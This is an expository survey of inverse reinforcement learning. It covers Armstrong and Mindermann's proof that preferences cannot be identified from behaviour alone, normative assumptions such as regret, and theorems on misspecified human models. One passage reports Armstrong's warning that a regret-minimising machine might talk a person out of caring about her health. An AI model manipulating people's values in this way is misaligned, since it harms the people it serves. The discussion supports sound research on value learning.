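So far the analyst has had the right human model, but in practice nobody can give him one. Suppose he still knows the woman's whole policy and how her surroundings work, but not how she gets from what she wants to what she does. He must then infer both her wants and her way of planning from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, he can learn nothing about what she wants.

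### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann call a person's way of getting from wants to actions her *planner*, p. It is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so it contains all her skill and biases. A person is then modeled as a pair (p, R), and her policy is π = p(R). Assuming Boltzmann rationality or another standard human model amounts to choosing p in advance. To keep the algebra simple, each policy here picks a single action in each state, and every reward lies between −1 and 1.

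A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 of the paper is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, including reward functions that the observed person would find horrifying.

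The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner p that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Her behaviour therefore rules out only the planners that could never have produced it, and it rules out no reward function.

Observing the walker in more environments doesn't reveal what she likes when her way of planning is unknown, although it helped earlier to watch her with a different discount factor or after the bridge was repaired. The analyst can treat the environment as part of the state, so that π covers what she does in all of them. A planner that ignores the reward function it is given will still reproduce all of that behavior.

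### Cake every evening

A woman orders cake after dinner every evening. Her friends think she wants to stay healthy but finds dessert hard to refuse when it is in front of her. Suppose the cake gives her 0.3 in pleasure tonight and does 0.4 in harm to her health later, so she would be better off by 0.1 without it. At the table, though, she counts future harm at half its size, so the cake looks worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and she orders it. Her friends' explanation pairs a reward R, which includes both the pleasure and the harm to her health, with a planner p, which gives future effects half their weight.

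Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs from her policy alone, and all of them fit her behaviour perfectly.

In one explanation, she orders cake without having any preferences. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner, written p_π, returns the policy π for any reward function.

In another, she wants exactly the things she does and pursues them perfectly. Her reward function R_π gives her 1 for the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 for any other action. Her greedy planner, p_g, always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to order cake this evening because π prescribes it.

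In the last pair, (−p_g, −R_π), she always does what she least wants to do. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair is compatible because the two minus signs cancel: −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

| Pair | What she wants | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends' (p, R) | Health, more than cake | Halves the future | Keeping dessert out of sight |
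| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Does the same whatever she wants | Nothing makes any difference |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Letting her carry on |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not to do anything she does | As badly as possible | Stopping her every time |

An analyst who uses any of these pairs will correctly predict that she orders cake tomorrow.

### How much an assistant could lose

If behaviour excludes no reward function, an assistant might still look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is a limit to this, using a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of the assistant's policy π when her true reward function is R. Then for every π,

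the largest Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × the largest Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

The bound holds because every reward function R has an opposite, −R, that is also a candidate. Let R be the reward function with the largest difference between the value of its best policy, B, and the value of its worst, W. Let v be the value of the assistant's policy under R. The assistant's regret is B − v if R is the true reward function, and v − W if −R is. These two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of B − W or more.

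Suppose a person values either cake at 1 and no cake at −1, or the reverse, and her assistant doesn't know which. Always serving cake could leave her 2 worse off than the best choice would. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average in either case, and no policy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

This is a bound on the worst case, and it doesn't give the probability of that case. Most people would reject the idea that the woman hates everything she does. Her behaviour fits that idea perfectly, so they must be rejecting it because of assumptions they already held.

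### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists face a similar problem because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and they respond by preferring simpler curves. In machine learning, a preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around similar theorems, known as "no free lunch" results. The friends' explanation sounds simpler than one in which the woman fails perfectly at everything, so we might hope to choose it by Occam's razor.

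Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the object. A million ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million random digits almost always have high complexity because a program has to list them to print them. The corresponding prior gives each pair a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K, where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability.

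The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the friends' pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a few basic operations to be short to write. These include running a planner on a reward function, wrapping a policy in a planner that ignores its input, turning a policy into the reward function R_π, and negating both halves of a pair. They call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into its degenerate or sign-flipped counterparts adds at most c bits.

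Proposition 7 is that, in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits. The proof builds one from the other:

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, and call its complexity K.
2. Run its planner on its reward function, which gives π.
3. Turn π into a degenerate pair, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and attaching a reward of zero.
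4. These operations add at most c bits, so the degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c. It also fits π, so its complexity can't be below K.

By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is compatible with her policy, then (−p, −R) is too, and their complexities differ by at most c. So for every explanation of her behaviour, there is another that is about equally simple and in which she wants the exact opposite.

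Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't rule out the pair with no preferences, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs look slow, because the greedy planner has to check every action. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's program, recognise its form and run π directly. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because every degenerate pair has one half that is almost trivially simple. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as one that describes a woman as acting from blind habit in half of all states and, in the rest, as perfectly pursuing a preference for whatever she does.

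### Is the friends' explanation more complex?

Proposition 7 places the degenerate pairs near the minimum but does not establish where the friends' pair lies. If c is 10 bits and the friends' pair is the simplest of all, it could be up to 1,024 times as probable as the pair with no preferences, and Occam's razor would have worked. If the friends' pair is instead 100 bits above the minimum, the pair with no preferences is at least 2⁹⁰ times as probable, and no observation will change those odds.

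Armstrong and Mindermann think the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the simplest one, but this is an informal conjecture (Conjecture 9) that they support with qualitative arguments. They point out that a formal definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the whole problem.

Their main argument is that describing a person's biases takes a lot of information. In an experiment on *anchoring* by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. Besides the fact that anchoring exists, the planner has to include how strong the effect is for a given person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full pair of planner and reward function gives the person's regret in every state, which is a map of all her mistakes. The degenerate pairs give trivial maps, in which she either never makes a mistake or always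 makes the worst possible one.

They also argue that much of this information is not in her policy. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the verdict depends on who is judging and what they have just heard, choosing one verdict adds information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and they haven't found one.

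These arguments have a gap, because they don't show that the friends' pair is more complex than the shortest program for her policy. The pair is complex, but so is her policy, and the shortest program for it might work by running the friends' planner on the friends' reward function. A brain produced her behaviour, and if that brain contains something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest description of what she does may use them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the friends' pair, because each would have to contain it in order to produce π.

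If the arguments for Conjecture 9 worked, they would seem to show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature either. Any history of the universe is compatible with an empty starting point and a law that lists everything that happens, or with a starting point that contains the whole history and a law that does nothing. Physicists haven't finished their theory either, but few of them conclude that simplicity is no guide.

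The map of mistakes gives Armstrong and Mindermann a partial answer. A program for the friends' pair can be used to produce both her policy and the map, so it is at least as long, give or take a few bits, as the shortest program that produces both. Unless some short rule derives the map from her policy, the friends' pair is more complex than her policy. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that none exists. The evidence isn't strong, because the rule might be "find the shortest program for π and look inside", which nobody can carry out. So the conjecture is plausible but unproved.

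The parallel with physics also fails in another way. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, considers a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. A physicist could use either theory, so it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. In the case of the woman and her cake, it does matter which pair is more probable, because pairs that predict the same behaviour call for different help from an assistant.

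### The opposite of what she wants

Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the friends' pair is the simplest of all, the opposite pair is only slightly more complex. In the opposite pair, she dislikes the taste of cake (−0.3) but likes its effect on her health (+0.4), so ordering it is good for her on balance. Her planner gives future effects half their weight and then picks the worse option. An assistant who believed her friends would keep the dessert trolley away from her table, while one who believed the opposite pair would send it over.

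Suppose the assistant considers only these two pairs and gives the opposite one a probability of q. The average of the two reward functions is then (1 − q)R − qR, or (1 − 2q)R. An assistant that maximises average reward will act exactly as R requires if q is below one half, and exactly against R if q is above it. At one half, it has no reason to prefer any action. If shorter programs are treated as more probable, a difference of a few bits in length could decide which pair the assistant favours. Adding two minus signs to a program makes it slightly longer, but the opposite pair can be written without them. A program that searches for the lowest total is as short as one that searches for the highest, and a list of costs is as short as a list of benefits. Which pair has the shorter program could therefore depend on the programming language.

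A reader called Veedrac objected that the proposition is about pairs of mathematical functions, and that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) replied that saying a person has certain preferences is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world.

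That reply seems too quick, because the paper contains a case where looking inside the person helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a pair of tens in his hand could beat. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his behaviour that he does. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

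So the mechanism can contain evidence that the policy lacks. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. If Alice were human, someone would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

### Why better prediction does not help

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the same difficulty in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, without proving any theorems. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because nobody will ever have such a table, and he considers even this version wide open.

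Christiano considers what inverse reinforcement learning is for, and argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so the model of her errors is essential. Researchers normally improve a model by making it predict better, but that doesn't help here, because every pair in the cake example already predicts perfectly.

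He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect science to supply the missing model as a matter of course. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue on their behalf. This also limits the hope that the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains what that person wants. Even if the program divided neatly into a goal and a planner, the person might not recognise the goal.

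### Assumptions that choose between explanations

Behaviour and simplicity don't settle the matter. Settling it takes a further assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines this as an assumption that can separate two pairs even though they produce the same policy. People evidently make such assumptions, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This fits awkwardly with the evidence about Americans and Indians, which they cite to show how much such judgements vary. Agreement also shows only that people share an assumption, and they could all be wrong.

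Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* cannot establish what *ought* to be without a further premise. The comparison is logically apt, but whether the woman would rather give up cake looks more like a question of psychology than of ethics. An "ought" enters more clearly when somebody decides which of her actions count as mistakes and whether to help her avoid them.

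In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies Hume's is-ought argument to value learning in general. He considers the reply that one can assume a framework, such as a utility function, and use data to fill in the details. He answers that this moves the gap between facts and values without closing it, because the framework is itself a normative commitment. He is right, but moving the gap can still be worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward function will make it possible to infer the rest from data.

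The economists Kőszegi and Rabin similarly argue that conclusions about people's welfare always rest on something more than their choices and the hypothesis that they are rational. They think that, with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both what people want and what mistakes they make. Suppose a gambler accepts worse odds on black whenever red has come up several times in a row. If the analyst assumes that he wants money and doesn't care about colours, the pattern shows that he falsely believes black has become more likely. Without that assumption, he could equally just prefer betting on black after a run of reds.

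Armstrong's own leading candidate is regret. Suppose the woman says every morning that she wishes she hadn't had the cake. By itself this changes nothing, because talking is behaviour too, and all the pairs can account for it. The perfect pursuer says it because saying it is one of the things she wants to do. But if the analyst assumes that what she says about her regrets is true, most of the explanations fail:

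- A woman with no preferences has nothing to regret, and neither has a perfect pursuer of her own acts.
- A perfect failure would regret everything, including catching the right bus to work, and she doesn't.
- In the opposite of her friends' pair, the cake was good for her, so she would have no reason to regret it.

The friends' pair is not ruled out. Simplicity also becomes useful again here, as Armstrong explains in the *Normative assumptions* post on regret. One can still invent a planner that is rational about some things and perverse about others, but such a planner needs more and more special clauses if the person's actions keep matching what she says she values.

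The assumption should be judged by whether it gives a good definition of what people want. Armstrong does not claim that it is true, since no observation could show that. He warns in the same post that, without further limits, it could produce a machine that merely minimises regret, and the easiest way to do that might be to talk the woman out of caring about her health. He suggests asking people which kinds of regret are usually genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Trusting their answers, or choosing which signs to trust, is a further normative assumption.

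In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models people who compare two options without always noticing what matters. The log-odds of choosing A over B are η + β × Δ, where Δ is how much better A really is, β is how much attention the person pays, and η is a default leaning towards A. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three. If someone picks A 73% of the time (log-odds of about 1) and β = 1, A could be better by 1 with no default leaning, or worse by 1 with a default leaning of 2. This is the same ambiguity as in Theorem 1 but in a much simpler model, so it doesn't come only from allowing bizarre planners.

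The problem arises in the games played by language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). The value of a move in these games changes with what the analyst assumes about the player's planning or its partner's responses, even when the player's preferences stay the same.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weak assumption about the planner. The person is still learning, and the analyst assumes only that her average loss, compared with the best she could have done, shrinks towards zero. In general, the analyst can then infer only her preferred action in each state, as with the optimal walker. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, he can bound the largest error in the estimated reward function, and the bound depends on how often she visited each state. But to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, she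 would have to know the exact value of every action open to her, which a person who is still learning does not know.

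## Proofs about a human model that is slightly wrong

A woman walking to work can stop at a café for a reward of 1 or walk on to a bakery, one step later, for a reward of 3. With γ = 0.5, the bakery is worth 1.5 to her when she reaches the café, so with β = 1 she walks on 62% of the time.

An analyst watches until he knows this percentage exactly. He has the right β and knows what the café is worth to her, but he assumes γ = 0.9. From the 62% he correctly works out that walking on is worth 0.5 more to her than stopping. He then solves 0.9 × x − 1 = 0.5 and concludes that the bakery gives her 1.67.

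Now the bakery moves, and she needs six steps to reach it instead of one. The analyst plans for her with γ = 0.9. Under her true reward the bakery is worth 3 × 0.9⁶ = 1.59, so walking on is the better choice. Under his estimate it is worth only 0.89, so he sends her to the café.

His guess for γ was far off. With a closer guess of 0.55, he would have put the bakery's reward at 2.73. In this example, the error in the estimate shrinks along with the error in the human model. Researchers have reached conclusions that seem to conflict about whether this holds in general, largely because they count different things as a small error.

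### What robustness means

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question a precise form. Write f for the human model that the analyst assumes and p for the woman's planner. If her true reward function is R*, the analyst sees the policy p(R*). With unlimited data he settles on some reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) = p(R*). The human model f is *robust* to the planner p if four conditions hold:

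1. Whenever f(R̂) = p(R*), the reward functions R̂ and R* are equivalent.
2. Every policy that p can produce, f can produce too.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and p are different.

The first condition is the most important, and it covers every possible R*, however unlikely. The second avoids the question of what an algorithm does with behaviour that its human model rules out. The third requires that the analyst get an acceptable answer when his model is right. Without it, a model that can't interpret some behaviour could pass by luck, because the human's planner happened never to produce that behaviour. The fourth only requires that the model differ from the human's planner, so that there is an error to be robust to.

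Two reward functions can be equivalent in two senses. In the strict sense, they rank all policies in the same order. In the looser sense, they only need to have the same optimal policies. The looser sense is enough for an assistant that is certain to find an optimal policy. An assistant that can only find a fairly good policy also needs to know which fairly good policies are better than others.

Skalse and Abate then prove, as a lemma, that if f meets the third condition, it is robust to exactly those planners that act as f would for an equivalent reward function. An analyst can therefore find the errors to which f is robust by listing the changes to a reward function that don't matter and working out how each one affects behaviour under f.

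### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Of these, only multiplication changes how a Boltzmann-rational person acts, and doubling all her rewards has the same effect on her choices as doubling β. So by the strict standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to an error in β. This is Theorem 57 in the longer paper on partial identifiability, where Skalse and Abate restate and extend their results. Theorem 59 is the corresponding result for the entropy-maximising model and its weight α.

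The true β can differ between reward functions, so people who want different things may be reliable to different degrees. But each person's β must be the same in all states. If an analyst uses β = 1 throughout for the person whose β halves when she is in a hurry, he infers that she prefers A to B as strongly as C to D, though the strengths are really 1 and 2. He then concludes that getting A and D is as good for her as getting B and C, when B and C together are better by 1.

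Other continuous human models probably share this tolerance for errors of scale. Suppose that a small change in rewards always causes only a small change in behaviour, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive number causes no change. Shrinking a person's rewards towards zero would then leave her behaviour unchanged, but would also bring it as close as one likes to that of a person with no preferences. Everybody would therefore behave alike (Skalse and Abate, Proposition 61). So if a continuous model predicts different behaviour for different people, its predictions must depend on the scale of their rewards in at least some cases, and an error in a parameter like β amounts to a change of scale.

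The Boltzmann model does much better by the looser standard. Theorem 56 covers every planner that, in each state, gives every action some chance and the best action the highest probability, however it ranks the others. Suppose that route A is best for a walker and B is second best, and that she takes A 70% of the time, C 20% and B 10%. With β = 1, the analyst correctly infers that A is best but wrongly infers that C is better than B by 0.69. This mistake does her no harm while A is open, but if A closes, the analyst will wrongly favor C over B.

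So the Boltzmann formula can be quite wrong about the pattern of a person's mistakes and still lead to the right advice. But it fails for the mistakes people most want help with, such as those of the woman who orders cake every evening and the person who reaches to the left without looking. In both cases the most likely action isn't the best one, and the analyst takes the mistake for a preference.

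An analyst who assumes optimal behaviour has no margin for error in that assumption (Theorem 58). Under the strict standard, the optimality model fails in all but the simplest case even when it is correct, because it doesn't determine the ranking of the other policies. Under the looser standard, the proof is short. Suppose the inferred reward R̂ always has the same optimal policies as the true reward R*. Then optimal behaviour, ties included, is the same for both. The analyst inferred R̂ by assuming the observed behaviour was optimal for it, so that behaviour was also optimal for R* and the model of the human contained no error.

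The entropy-maximising model falls between the other two. An entropy-maximising person may be more likely to take a suboptimal action than the best one, because she also values having varied choices later. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the planners that this model tolerates under the looser standard.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the standard models is robust to an error in γ or in the transition probabilities, even by the looser standard. Theorem 63 extends the result about γ to every human model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, provided that the person's actions affect what happens next. Theorem 62 extends the result about transition probabilities to every model in which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. This includes any model in which choices depend on rewards only through Q, because redistribution leaves Q unchanged.

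For the discount factor γ, suppose the woman uses γ₂ and the analyst assumes a different value, γ₁. Anyone judging his answer has to pick a discount factor γ₃, which can't equal both.

- If γ₃ differs from hers, there are two reward functions that make her behave identically but have different optimal policies at γ₃. The analyst sees the same behaviour in both cases and gives the same answer, so he is wrong in at least one of them.
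- If γ₃ differs from his, there are two such reward functions under his own model, and it fails the third condition.

Skalse and Abate (2023) presumed that if the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ were close, the inferred reward function would lead to similar policies, but they left that case for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. It compares reward functions using the authors' STARC distance, which runs from 0 when two reward functions rank policies the same way to 1 when their rankings are opposite. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, the analyst can't guarantee any distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The same holds for the transition probabilities.

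The figure of 0.5 follows from the transfer theorems. Two reward functions that make the woman behave identically can be about 1 apart, and no single answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both. At a distance of 0.5, two standardised reward functions point in directions 60 degrees apart, where 0 degrees is full agreement and 180 degrees is exact opposition.

These are worst cases, and they require extreme rewards. If the walker's true rewards on route A are a loss of 900 on the first leg and a gain of 1,010 on the second, then with γ = 0.89 route B is better for her by 6.1, and she nearly always takes it. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 also infers that B is better by 6.1, but at γ = 0.9 her true rewards make A better by 4.

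The theorems may not apply if an analyst can rule out such rewards. In Skalse and Abate's example, only one kind of step carries any reward, so the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal and an error in it does no harm. They also describe a case in which her reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of plausible ones, and the algorithm chooses from this set whenever it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the answer is right at least 95% of the time. Somebody still has to find a set small enough for the model to be robust and large enough to contain her reward function.

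Assuming that errors in γ are small may also be optimistic. Skalse and Abate note that studies of how fast people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates. Much of the behavioural research also suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that, whereas all three standard models assume a constant γ. Whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting is an open question.

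### Knowing the bridge better than she does

An analyst who knows the true transition probabilities can still put the wrong ones into his human model, because the model should use the probabilities the person believes. Suppose the walker gets 10 for crossing the bridge and 6 for going round, and she believes the bridge holds 70% of the time. She expects 7 from trying the bridge, so with β = 1 she tries it 73% of the time.

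The analyst knows that the bridge holds half the time, and he assumes that she knows it too. He solves 0.5 × x = 7 and infers that getting across gives her 14, so he mistakes her false belief about the bridge for a stronger wish to cross it. He therefore advises her to keep trying the bridge. With her true reward and the true odds, trying it is worth 5, and she should go round.

### Behaviour that is nearly as predicted

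An analyst may not know which parameter is wrong, and may believe only that the woman's behaviour stays close to what his model predicts. He is in a similar position if his model is right but he has estimated her policy from a limited number of choices. Skalse and Abate prove that small departures are guaranteed to cause only small errors if and only if the human model gives clearly different policies to reward functions that are far apart. They also prove that no continuous human model does this, whatever distance below 1 counts as far apart.

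For example, two people with β = 1 might be nearly indifferent between A and B. The first prefers A by 0.02 and chooses it 50.5% of the time. The second prefers B by 0.02 and chooses A 49.5% of the time. Their reward functions are at distance 1, the greatest possible, but the rates at which they choose A differ by only one percentage point. A slight departure from the Boltzmann formula, or sampling noise in a few hundred choices, could make either person look like the other.

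Neither of them can lose much, since the wrong option is worse by only 0.02. The STARC distance doesn't show how small this loss is, because it reflects losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, which here is also 0.02. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate concede that the problem their proof demonstrates arises only for reward functions very close to zero, which they expect to be rare.

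Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem. The 2024 paper proves the same result for any set that contains all the reward functions of some fixed length. Someone whose utilities for two options are 100.02 and 100 is as close to indifferent as before, even though both numbers are large. The analyst would need to know that the differences in utility between the person's options are large.

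### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the reward x for reaching the bakery, and assume that the data identify a single true value θ*. The analyst's estimate θ̂ is the value that makes the recorded choices most probable under his human model. They measure his error by the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*.

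They measure the error in the human model by the *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same actions:

KL(p, f) = Σ p(a) × log [p(a) / f(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and f(a) is the probability that the assumed model assigns to that action. The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every action, and positive otherwise.

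Their first theorem is bad news. It concerns problems with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any small positive number ε, they construct a planner whose divergence from the assumed model stays below ε in every state and for every reward function. Every action in the dataset is the likeliest one under the true parameters. Yet, as they state the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ. (If the analyst's estimate lies in the middle of the range, no candidate is that far from it, and the construction guarantees only a quarter.)

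In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ measures how strongly she prefers high numbers. The analyst sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, but it is close to 0. Someone with a θ that low overrates a tiny interval around the number 1, which makes her a billion times more likely to pick a number there than the assumed model predicts. The interval is so narrow that she still hardly ever picks from it, which keeps the divergence small.

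Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely. Her bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the analyst recorded, and nearby actions would have to be far less likely. She would also rarely produce the dataset that misleads him.

Their second theorem rules her out with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Take the logarithm of the probability of any action and let θ vary. The resulting curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c above zero. This has to hold for both the true planner and the assumed model. Then

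the expected value of (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × the average KL divergence

where the average runs over the states that the person visits, and the divergence is taken at the true parameters θ*.

The printed proof contains a step that doesn't hold as written, because it treats a quantity that can be negative as a KL divergence. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. Let L(θ) be the average of −log f(a) over what the person does, where f is the assumed model with parameters θ. The analyst's estimate θ̂ is the value that makes L smallest.
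2. The curve of L bends upwards at a rate of at least c, so L(θ*) is at least (c/2) × (θ̂ − θ*)² higher than L(θ̂).
3. L is never below the entropy of the person's own behaviour, and L(θ*) exceeds that entropy by exactly the average KL divergence at θ*. So L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is at most that divergence.
4. Putting the last two steps together and multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

In the café example, the analyst's model with γ = 0.9 predicts that a woman with x = 3 would walk on 85% of the time, but she actually does so 62% of the time. The divergence is 0.147. If the analyst knows that x lies between 0 and 5, c is about 0.023 and the bound on the squared error is about 13, while the actual squared error is 1.78. If x might be as high as 10, c drops to 0.00027 and the bound rises to about 1,100, although no squared error in that range could exceed 100. c shrinks because a woman who already goes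 to the bakery almost every day can hardly go more often if it improves, so the theorem's bound is weaker when people choose more reliably.

Log-concavity can also fail. Roughly, it requires that an action that starts to lose its appeal as θ rises never regains it. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Raising the reward for chocolate will never make that person switch to vanilla. But they also found a counterexample on a grid of nine squares. Going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. It is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An analyst who sees a person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high. Skalse and Abate call the assumption opaque and object that Hong and colleagues leave open how often it holds.

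Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward falls with a particular kind of improvement in the human model. It doesn't establish their conclusion that improving the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Suppose the café analyst had paired his wrong γ of 0.9 with a wrong β of 0.29. The two mistakes would have cancelled, so his model would have predicted 62% at x = 3, with a divergence of zero, and he would have inferred the right reward. Correcting β to 1 would make his model more realistic but raise the divergence to 0.147 and bring back the estimate of 1.67. He could not detect this from the choices, because calculating the divergence at θ* requires knowing θ*.

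### Long plans and hidden information

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. Let R_max be the largest reward in absolute size and k the number of actions. If a person acts on false transition probabilities, the average divergence is at most

2·k·R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that she believes in and those that the analyst assumes. One case that Hong and colleagues have in mind is the *illusion of control*, in which people think that chance events depend on them more than they do. For *myopia*, in which a person discounts with γ* and the analyst assumes a larger γ̂, the average divergence is at most

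2·k·R_max / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)] × |γ̂ − γ*|

Multiplying either expression by 2/c gives an upper bound on the expected squared error. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. In the café example, with two actions and a largest reward of 3, the second expression is 96, while the true divergence is 0.147.

The limits also grow quickly with patience (a higher discount factor). With the same two actions and rewards, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.49 give a limit of 0.47, while 0.99 and 0.98, which also differ by 0.01, give a limit of 600.

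*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, discusses long-term plans among other cases. One example is a student who works every night to do well in an exam. The work is unpleasant at the time and makes sense only because of its much later result, so the analyst has to model a long chain of decisions correctly. Suitable records are also scarce, because online services tend to hold short snapshots of many people's lives and seldom follow one person for months.

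A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward when the delay is long. Suppose that someone with γ = 0.99 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after 100 steps. The later reward is worth 1.10 to her now. To match that present value, an analyst who assumes γ = 0.98 would have to infer a later reward of 8.3, nearly three times the true value. If the delay were a single step, he would infer 3.03.

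Steinhardt and Evans also worried about people who act on information that the analyst can't see. Suppose the engineers have repaired the bridge so that it holds 90% of the time, but a neighbour has told the walker that it is closed. She still wants to get across, but she expects any attempt to fail, so she goes round. The analyst assumes that she knows about the repair, so to explain why she so rarely tries the bridge, he has to conclude that getting across is worth nothing to her.

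He has overlooked one remark by a neighbour, but his human model is badly wrong. Given her true reward, the model predicts that she would try the bridge 95% of the time, but she tries it 0.25% of the time. The divergence is about 3.0, twenty times that in the café case. A human model that leaves out something seemingly trivial can be far from correct in the sense the theorem requires.

### Two verdicts on the same estimate

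A small change to the café example shows how the theorems of Hong and colleagues and those of Skalse and Abate can both hold. If the bakery gives the woman a reward of 1.9, with γ = 0.5 as before, it is worth 0.95 to her as she passes the café, and she walks on slightly less than half the time. The analyst assumes γ = 0.55 and infers a reward of 1.73.

This estimate is good by Hong and colleagues' measure, with a squared error of 0.03, but as bad as possible by Skalse and Abate's, the STARC distance. At γ = 0.55 the bakery is worth 1.045, so she should walk on, but the analyst values it at 0.95 and recommends the café. The STARC distance is 1 because he has ranked her only two options in the wrong order. If she follows his advice, she loses 0.045 in value.

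The café example has one unknown number, and her choices determine it once γ and β are fixed. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that choices determine the reward in this way, because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. This assumption excludes the enormous, mutually cancelling rewards that Skalse and Abate's results about γ depend on. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well. They require the right policies for every reward function a person might have, while Hong and colleagues take one true θ* and ask how far the estimate will be from it on average.

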